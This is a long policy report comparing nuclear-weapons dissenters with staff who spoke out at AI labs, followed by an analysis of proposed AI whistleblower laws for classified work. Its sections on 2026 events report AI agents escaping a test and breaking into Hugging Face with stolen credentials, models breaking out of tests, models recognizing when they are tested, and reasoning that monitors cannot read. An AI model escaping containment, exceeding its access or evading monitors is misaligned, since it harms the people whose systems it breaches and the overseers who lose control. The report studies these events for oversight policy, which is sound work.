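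No member supported the all-out effort. Six of the eight who attended, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack just as well. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the President to invite other countries to renounce it too. The same report urged the AEC to develop atomic bombs for battlefield use, so the members were not against nuclear weapons in general. They also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super to explain the decision to the public.

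Few dissenters have had a better channel for their views than the scientists who advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked for their advice, and the commissioners cited it in their memorandum on the bomb, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Unlike the 1945 petition, the scientists' advice reached President Truman. He rejected it in January 1950 and ordered work on the bomb to continue.

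The committee was right to doubt the design it reviewed, which never worked. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later, although the committee's majority had thought it might not manage this within a decade. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, still judged the committee's advice basically correct. He argued that the United States could have relied on its large atomic bombs and caught up quickly after any Soviet test. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on.

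In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its general manager was now Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had forwarded the wartime petitions to Groves. Nichols's letter of charges listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his past associations with communists and a false story he had told security officers in 1943.

At the hearing in spring 1954, the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the committee's advice. Oppenheimer testified that its opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. Robb then quoted the majority's statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and asked whether the statement opposed only a crash program. "No. It opposed the program," Oppenheimer replied, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Robb was using candid advice that Oppenheimer had written for a few officials as evidence against him. The FBI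 had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets.

The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal but cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason for its decision. On June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the decision by four to one. They said he had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb, and based their ruling on his associations and untruthfulness.

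Rabi had signed an equally blunt opinion in 1949, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. So the advice alone did not end careers, but it made Oppenheimer powerful enemies who could use his past against him. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against him because the AEC had broken its own rules.

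### Sakharov's objections to testing

Sakharov's work on the bomb gave him access to Soviet leaders, although he had no advisory committee. In 1958 he published an estimate that radioactive carbon from nuclear tests would kill about 6,600 people per megaton over thousands of years. He assumed that the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. The government let him publish because it had just suspended its own tests and wanted the United States to do the same.

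In 1961 Sakharov passed Nikita Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would endanger negotiations on a test ban. Khrushchev told him, in front of other scientists and officials, to leave politics to the politicians. The following year Sakharov tried to stop a large test that he thought merely duplicated another. He telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead.

Sakharov may have had one success. In 1962 he suggested to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the weapons program, that the Soviet Union accept a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, which were the hardest to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. The United States had proposed a similar limit years earlier, so it is unclear how much his suggestion mattered.

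In 1967 Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of an American proposal to limit missile defences, and asked to publish his arguments. The leadership refused. In 1968 he let an essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, circulate unofficially, and the *New York Times* soon published it. The essay revealed no weapons secrets, but Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the nuclear weapons program, barred him from the secret installation where he had worked for 18 years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, much as Sakharov had urged.

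Officials tolerated Sakharov's objections for a decade while he kept them private. They removed him from secret work when he addressed the public, even though he had disclosed no secrets. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky.

### Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin had more freedom to publish because their evidence was not secret. Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, had set up a biomedical division at Livermore in the early 1960s, and Tamplin worked with him there. The AEC funded the division to study the health effects of radiation.

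Federal guidelines allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year from the peaceful use of atomic energy. In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, first presented in October 1969, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) argued that the limit should be ten times lower. They took the same arguments to a Senate subcommittee that November. In their worst case, if everyone received the full permitted dose, 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year, according to The Nation's *John Gofman’s Nuclear Courage*.

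The AEC denied that its standards were inadequate, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed its position in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970). The agency's best argument was that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than the limit, so the 32,000 deaths would never happen. Gofman and Tamplin replied, in effect, that a limit should be safe even if people reach it.

Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was too high, at roughly twice the number of deaths that today's usual risk estimate gives. That estimate is about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive one rad, or 17,000 deaths a year for 200 million people at 0.17 rads each. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. The committee agreed with Gofman and Tamplin's main recommendation and called the existing limit unnecessarily high.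 Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* traces the committee's creation to Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970. Calabrese is critical of the committee's result because he disputes the assumption that very small doses cause cancer at all.

By then the two men were losing their funding. The Nation reports that in 1972 the AEC stopped paying for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff, and later threatened the $250,000 that supported Gofman's cancer research. After the National Cancer Institute turned down his request for replacement money, Gofman resigned and went back to Berkeley. The article is sympathetic to Gofman, who had called the licensing of nuclear plants "random premeditated murder". The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* refers readers to a conflicting account by John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology and medicine programs.

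Retaliation through funding is hard to prove, because an agency can always say its priorities have changed. The AEC did not have to accuse either man of anything, and neither had a clearance decision to appeal.

### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff's case is the closest precedent for an argument about secret AI test results. Woodruff ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore, where physicists were trying to build an X-ray laser to shoot down Soviet missiles. The laser was part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars".

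The laser would get its energy from a nuclear bomb. Jeff Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes one published version, in which about 50 thin rods surrounded the bomb, each pointing at a different missile. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would turn some of the bomb's radiation into narrow beams of X-rays. To be useful as a weapon, the laser had to be very bright, and brightness depends on both the power of a beam and how little it spreads. A powerful beam that spread too widely would do no damage a thousand kilometres away.

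Livermore tested the idea in underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. Instruments measured the beam's total power, colour, spread and timing, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO) report *SDI Program* (1986). Few people doubted that the rods had produced some laser light, but the intense pulse affected the measuring device, so the calculated power was inaccurate. According to later accounts, the bomb also heated reflectors inside the instrument until they glowed, and the detector could register this glow as laser light.

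Meanwhile Teller and a younger Livermore physicist, Lowell Wood, were describing the laser to senior officials in terms that Woodruff considered "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compares their statements with Woodruff's objections and the laboratory's records:

| Statement | Woodruff's view | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Teller to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, December 1983: three test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was only "solid qualitative" | Three weeks later Woodruff himself called two of the three "quantitative" |
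| Same letter: the laser was ready for engineering | Important physics experiments remained | Woodruff's successor said in 1988 that it was still not ready |
| Teller to arms negotiator Paul Nitze, December 1984: one device the size of a desk could potentially destroy all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The design existed mainly in theory, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion |
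| Wood to CIA director William Casey, April 1985: tests had reached a stated laser energy and efficiency | They had not | Wood relied on results that Livermore corrected that summer |

Woodruff drafted letters to correct what Teller had told Keyworth and Nitze. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". He agreed with the technical comments in Woodruff's letter to Nitze but objected that it also discussed funding, and suggested that Woodruff talk to Nitze instead.

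Woodruff spoke with Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. In January 1984 he had sent Keyworth and other officials a memo on the laser's status, which called for more experiments before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible, and he met briefly with Keyworth a month later. Woodruff never got to make his case to Casey, or to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. Batzel therefore did not silence Woodruff completely, but Nitze could reread Teller's claims months later, while he had to rely on memory for Woodruff's corrections.

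Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. In a grievance letter to the University of California, which ran the laboratory, he explained that he felt staying would lend his credibility to Teller's and Wood's claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes the letter, in which Woodruff also alleged that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he "be given no assignments which would give me visibility". He nicknamed his windowless office "Gorky West", after Sakharov's place of exile. A university official told the newspaper that the dispute was "a valid difference of opinion".

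The letter became public in October 1987, when someone sent it to a group of scientists critical of Star Wars. Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate, and its 1988 report disappointed Woodruff's supporters. GAO found that Livermore's official briefings, including some of Woodruff's own, had made claims similar to most of those he criticised. The laboratory scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate. Two reviewers for the Energy Department had already concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. The officials who heard them said they had not felt misled.

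These findings weaken Woodruff's case, especially his memo to Keyworth. But GAO had agreed not to examine his grievance, so it did not rule on whether Batzel had retaliated. It also did not decide whose technical claims were correct. It treated the laboratory's official statements as the standard, even though the laboratory needed money for the same program. When a member of Congress demanded a retraction in 1989, GAO replied that it had accurately reported what the scientists said at the time, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

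Woodruff was right on the main point, that a weapon was not near. In late 1985 thirty members of Congress asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test until Livermore had fixed its instruments (Los Angeles Times, *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*). The Pentagon refused, and GAO later agreed that no delay had been necessary. Hecht writes that the test, on December 28, showed a dimmer beam than scientists had believed, and that efforts to focus it failed. Underground experiments continued until 1992, but nobody built the weapon.

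Woodruff's career partly recovered. A new director put him in charge of Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, and in 1990 he moved to Los Alamos. In the meantime, Energy Secretary John Herrington had warned weapons scientists that such arguments should be "fought out inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had tried to settle his dispute inside the lab for almost two years before he resigned.

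The argument over "quantitative" and "qualitative" agreement could easily recur in a secret AI program. GAO found that Livermore's scientists had never settled how close a result must be to a prediction to count as either. An AI team might similarly argue about whether a model that passes 96% of its safety tests is "reliable". A minister or general would probably see only that word, and an engineer who objected to it would have no agreed threshold to cite.

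### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Secrecy would affect dissenters in a state AI program in much the same way. No government prosecuted any of these five scientists for revealing secrets, but their employers could use clearances, job assignments and budgets against them. A state AI program would have all three. Secrecy also kept the public from judging the disputes for itself. In 1986, GAO told Congress that there had been no "design flaw" in Livermore's instruments, but that it could not explain why in an unclassified report.

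The Energy Department justified speeding up work on the X-ray laser by arguing that it could assess a possible Soviet one only by doing the research itself. Officials could defend almost any secret AI system in the same way by pointing to China, and an engineer who has not seen the intelligence on Chinese systems would struggle to answer them.

AI engineers who dissent have more choice of employer than nuclear weapons designers had. Only governments bought nuclear weapons, and when Woodruff left Livermore he went to the only other American laboratory that designed them. AI began as a commercial and academic field, so an unhappy engineer can usually find work at another company. That makes a threat to resign more persuasive, particularly if several colleagues make it together. This advantage would shrink if the government gathered the leading researchers into a single project.

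Outsiders also know much more about AI than they did about bombs. The 1985 laser test cost $30 million, and no university could have repeated it. Independent researchers can test a commercial model thousands of times for far less, and may publish a fault that a cleared engineer cannot mention. Their tests help less when the government has retrained a model on classified data, because the public version may behave differently. A second team with clearances could then check the retrained model. Los Alamos physicists did this for the X-ray laser, and their measurements helped expose Livermore's error.

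The most important difference may be that the danger from AI is itself uncertain. Both sides in 1949 agreed that a hydrogen bomb would kill enormous numbers of people if it worked and was used, but they disagreed about whether to build one. Someone who warns that people could lose control of an AI system must first persuade others that this could happen at all, with no record of AI catastrophes to cite as evidence. Gofman and Tamplin faced a similar problem, but they could draw on decades of data about people exposed to radiation, including survivors of the atomic bombings, and the Academy could check their calculations.

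Nuclear history can make dissenters look more reliable than they are. People remember Woodruff and Sakharov partly because events supported them, but the public would probably never have heard of a weapons engineer who raised a false alarm in a secret laboratory. An official who receives a warning about AI therefore cannot assume it is right because Woodruff was, but can have someone with access to the evidence check the warning and make sure that both sides of the argument reach the decision-maker in writing.

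## What happened when staff of commercial AI labs spoke out?

Most staff at commercial labs have no security clearance, so they can usually warn the public about AI without committing a crime. Several have done so since 2024, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, and they mainly risked their money and jobs.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

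The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its paperwork allowed this. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. The publicity worked because OpenAI had a reputation to protect and could change its own contracts quickly.

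Staff also complained about limits on their research while they worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left that October, wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. These limits resemble the prepublication review that cleared people face, except that Brundage could escape OpenAI's limits by resigning.

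### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, in April 2024. By his own account, the trouble began when he wrote a memo warning that foreign spies, especially China's, could steal the company's model weights and algorithms. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for this and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

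OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for a leak. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed his account of its security.

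Without the document, outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company that already resents an employee may punish a minor breach it would forgive in someone else.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

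The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request went furthest because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed. Judge Wilkinson objected in the Morison case that secrecy cannot depend on each employee's conscience. His objection applies here too, although a company's secrets usually matter less than a government's. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

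Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The signers could fairly answer that the agreements they were protesting against kept them from giving more, but readers still had little evidence to check.

### The pacing letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of tests and reached real computer systems.

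That month more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that some executives of those companies have also called for a slowdown. Staff could sign the letter without disclosing anything confidential because it proposed a change of policy. Their numbers probably also gave them some protection, since a lab that dismissed all its signers would lose much of its research staff.

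Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, acted alone when he announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He warned that people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon later repeated his warning in testimony, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

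Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before his equity there would have vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. This gives sceptics less reason to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned equity in OpenAI and his forecast could still be wrong.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that it would have to cut corners if it stayed under pressure to race. His warning was a prediction by a well-placed person rather than an accusation of any particular misconduct. He also thought that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about rivals and China, and used those fears to justify pressing on.

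### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI.

OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine its internal records of the incident. They published their report in late August. According to NPR, the report helped clarify the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, but METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief".

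Wang had co-led OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing". The three researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the pacing letter.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. The researchers say they each heard a different explanation:

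- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It did not tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that he had made every effort to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation.
- **Wang** says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
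- **Balesni** says that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies this. He was working with other labs on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and says that board members and senior executives knew about it. He also says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and Balesni worked on a safety method in which a person or a second AI checks that text for signs of misbehaviour. Newer models may reason in ways that nobody can read. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about this concern with OpenAI's Astra model. The three researchers deny that they were its source, and argue that the article undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason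 not to leak, but it does not prove that they didn't.

On October 9 OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations that OpenAI give outside auditors access, keep its models monitorable and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

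Further allegations emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. The three say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

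Disappearing messages prove little by themselves, because many people use them for privacy. But someone hiding a leak would use them too, and the deleted text might have shown whether there was one. Wang's email access had nothing to do with METR, which makes it harder to explain all three dismissals as punishment for that investigation. But OpenAI has not published evidence of any leak, and Korbak had difficulty answering the charge because the company didn't give him written reasons. The public evidence doesn't show which side is right.

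### What has happened since the dismissals

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They requested answers by November 13.

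The lawmakers also wrote, citing the *New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered Casar's previous letter in August.

In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI designed those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so the test overstates how well they work. Even so, the result suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

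The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Altman had promised on September 12 to expand outside evaluators' access, following Anthropic. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

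The researchers' fear about METR has therefore not come true so far. But an employee who works with the new assessors still needs to know which conversations could get them dismissed.

### What helped staff speak out, and what held them back

Coxon could resign on a Tuesday and reach millions of people by Wednesday because he did not need anyone's permission. Reporters could interview him without asking him to commit a crime. METR and Redwood could publish evidence about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had let them see its records and neither needed a clearance.

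The labs also compete for the same people. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment. A researcher with this kind of background has a fair chance of finding another job after a dispute, though some employers may hesitate to hire a known critic.

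Money was the clearest constraint. OpenAI no longer threatens to take vested equity from its critics, but staff who leave still forfeit unvested shares. Coxon's choice would have been harder for someone with a family and several years of unvested shares.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law limit what staff can say even after they leave. A trade secret is valuable business information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and the company can sue someone who discloses it. Stealing one can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, which the Espionage Act does not require. This intent would be difficult to prove if a researcher had sent test results to a safety group only to warn it.

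Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reported a dangerous model might not qualify if no law had been broken.

Fear of dismissal is harder to measure. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, colleagues saw her object and then lose her job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni also say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but staff who are afraid would find it difficult to say so publicly.

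### If the same facts had been classified

Suppose cleared staff of a state AI program had made four of these disclosures, and the government had classified the facts behind them.

| Disclosure | What happened at the lab | Who could lawfully hear the classified facts | What staff could publish | Penalty at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's planning document (2024) | He sent it to three outside researchers, and OpenAI dismissed him | Cleared managers and colleagues with a need to know, an inspector general and, through official procedures, Congress | A general essay on AI security, probably after review | Up to 10 years in prison for sending the document |
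| The pacing letter (2026) | Over a thousand staff of several companies signed it | As above, but signers in separate programs could not compare their reasons | A general call to slow down, after any review their agencies required | Loss of clearance for skipping a required review; prison only if the text revealed secrets |
| Coxon's resignation (2026) | He gave up unvested equity and reached over 100 million people | As above | His opinions about the AI race, probably after review | Loss of clearance for skipping a required review; up to 10 years for describing secret test results |
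| Evidence on the Hugging Face break-in (2026) | METR and Redwood published a report, and OpenAI later dismissed their contact | As above, plus outside evaluators only if they had clearances and a need to know | Little or nothing until the government declassified it | Up to 10 years for sharing the records |

Aschenbrenner's memo to the board might have been better received in a secret program, because security officials take foreign spies seriously. But if the program belonged to a private contractor, he could not have shown a classified memo to directors without clearances. Sending the planning document to outside researchers would have been a leak if it still contained any classified information, even with the most sensitive details removed.

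Under security clearances, the pacing letter could still have appeared as a statement of opinion, but collecting signatures would have been much harder. Its organisers could not have approached people in programs whose existence was secret, and a public list of signers might have revealed who worked in such a program. The closest precedent is Szilard's petition, which stayed classified for years after the war.

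Much of Coxon's warning might also have passed review, because he mainly gave opinions about where the race was heading. Review would probably have delayed it by weeks. But he could not have repeated everything he told Mills. He described models' ability to recognize when they are being tested as "just a daily fact" of working with them. The same remark from an engineer in a secret program could confirm how a classified model behaves. Coxon could have cited published research on the same problem, but readers would have had less reason to think he had seen it himself.

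Classification would have restricted the Hugging Face evidence the most. Evaluators with clearances could have investigated, but their report would have been classified too. Hugging Face could still have publicly reported the intrusion it saw on its own servers, though it might never have learned whose agents were responsible. If Korbak had discussed classified findings with an uncleared researcher over Signal, he would have risked prosecution as well as dismissal. Prosecutors would probably have used any disappearing messages as evidence that he knew the disclosure was forbidden.

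If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had been cleared staff on a classified program, they could have gone to an inspector general with a legal right to see the program's records. If the inspector general had acted quickly, the program might have improved its monitoring before the break-in. But the public learned of the OpenAI employees' warnings from the *New York Times*, and anyone who gave a newspaper the same details about a classified program would have risked prison.

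## Would the new American AI whistleblower laws cover classified work?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law written for AI staff, but members have proposed several, and California already has one. The most developed federal proposal would protect many employees of AI companies, including those on classified contracts, but only for reports that secrecy law already allows. It would do little for people who work directly for the government.

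### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect a "covered individual" who reports one of two kinds of problem. The term includes current and former employees and independent contractors.

The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The second is an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee can be wrong about the problem, as long as the belief is reasonable.

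S. 1792 adds national security, which the Whistleblower Protection Act's danger category leaves out. The bill would cover reports of a model leaking secret files, even if no one was injured.

The bill protects reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would probably have qualified. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning about the theft of model weights fits the first category almost exactly, but the bill would not have protected him for sending a document to three outside researchers, or Jacob Coxon for his public posts.

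An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue the employer before a federal jury if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

S. 1792 allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three from when the employee learned the important facts. But the employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, under procedures taken from an aviation safety law with a 90-day filing deadline. Nothing in the bill clearly replaces that deadline, so a cautious employee would file within 90 days.

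Supporters of the bill also dislike the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that this wording would make employees show both a danger and a poor response, and that a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The reasonable belief standard should reduce this problem. But an engineer who reports a danger the day they discover it may have no failure to report yet, because nobody has had time to respond.

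### Is a federal agency an "employer"?

S. 1792 defines an employer as "any person" engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting commerce, who pays a covered individual for work. The definition lists companies, contractors, partnerships and other entities, but not government agencies.

Courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Congress must also clearly waive the government's immunity before anyone can sue it for money. An NSA engineer or a civilian Air Force employee therefore almost certainly could not bring a claim under S. 1792.

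Employers under S. 1792 include the companies that run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks and the private companies that manage national laboratories. Unlike the existing contractor laws, the bill has no exclusion for intelligence work. An engineer at an AI company who was fired for reporting a fault in an NSA system could ask a jury for reinstatement, which section 3234 does not allow. The engineer would still have to show that the report was lawful.

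### What "lawful act" does to a classified report

S. 1792 forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information to a permitted recipient. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, uses the same phrase. The bill does not mention classified information or authorise anyone to disclose it, so whether a report containing such information is lawful depends on other laws.

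Suppose the engineer who found the false safety records in the supply-flight model works for an AI company on an air force contract, and the test results are classified.

| Recipient | Does S. 1792 list the recipient? | Could the engineer lawfully share the classified results? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared supervisor on the same contract | Yes | Yes |
| Company executive without a clearance | Yes, if the executive can act on the problem | No |
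| Defense Department inspector general | Not by name, but the office may count as a law enforcement agency | Yes, through secure channels |
| Member of Congress | Yes | Only if the member is entitled to the information |
| Outside AI evaluator | No | Only if the evaluator has a clearance and a need to know |
| Reporter | No | No |

The bill encourages staff to report a problem to the company executive who can fix it, but on a classified contract that executive may not be authorized to hear about it.

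The reasonable belief standard applies to the danger, not to the lawfulness of the report. If the engineer honestly but wrongly thought that a senator's aide had the right clearance, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and the bill did not apply. Protection would then depend on a sympathetic reading of "lawful", so the engineer would still be risking a career by reporting.

### The defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

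PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks S. 1792, lists the bill as still before the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The bill does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered "nearly identical protections" as an amendment to the defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the practical difference may be small.

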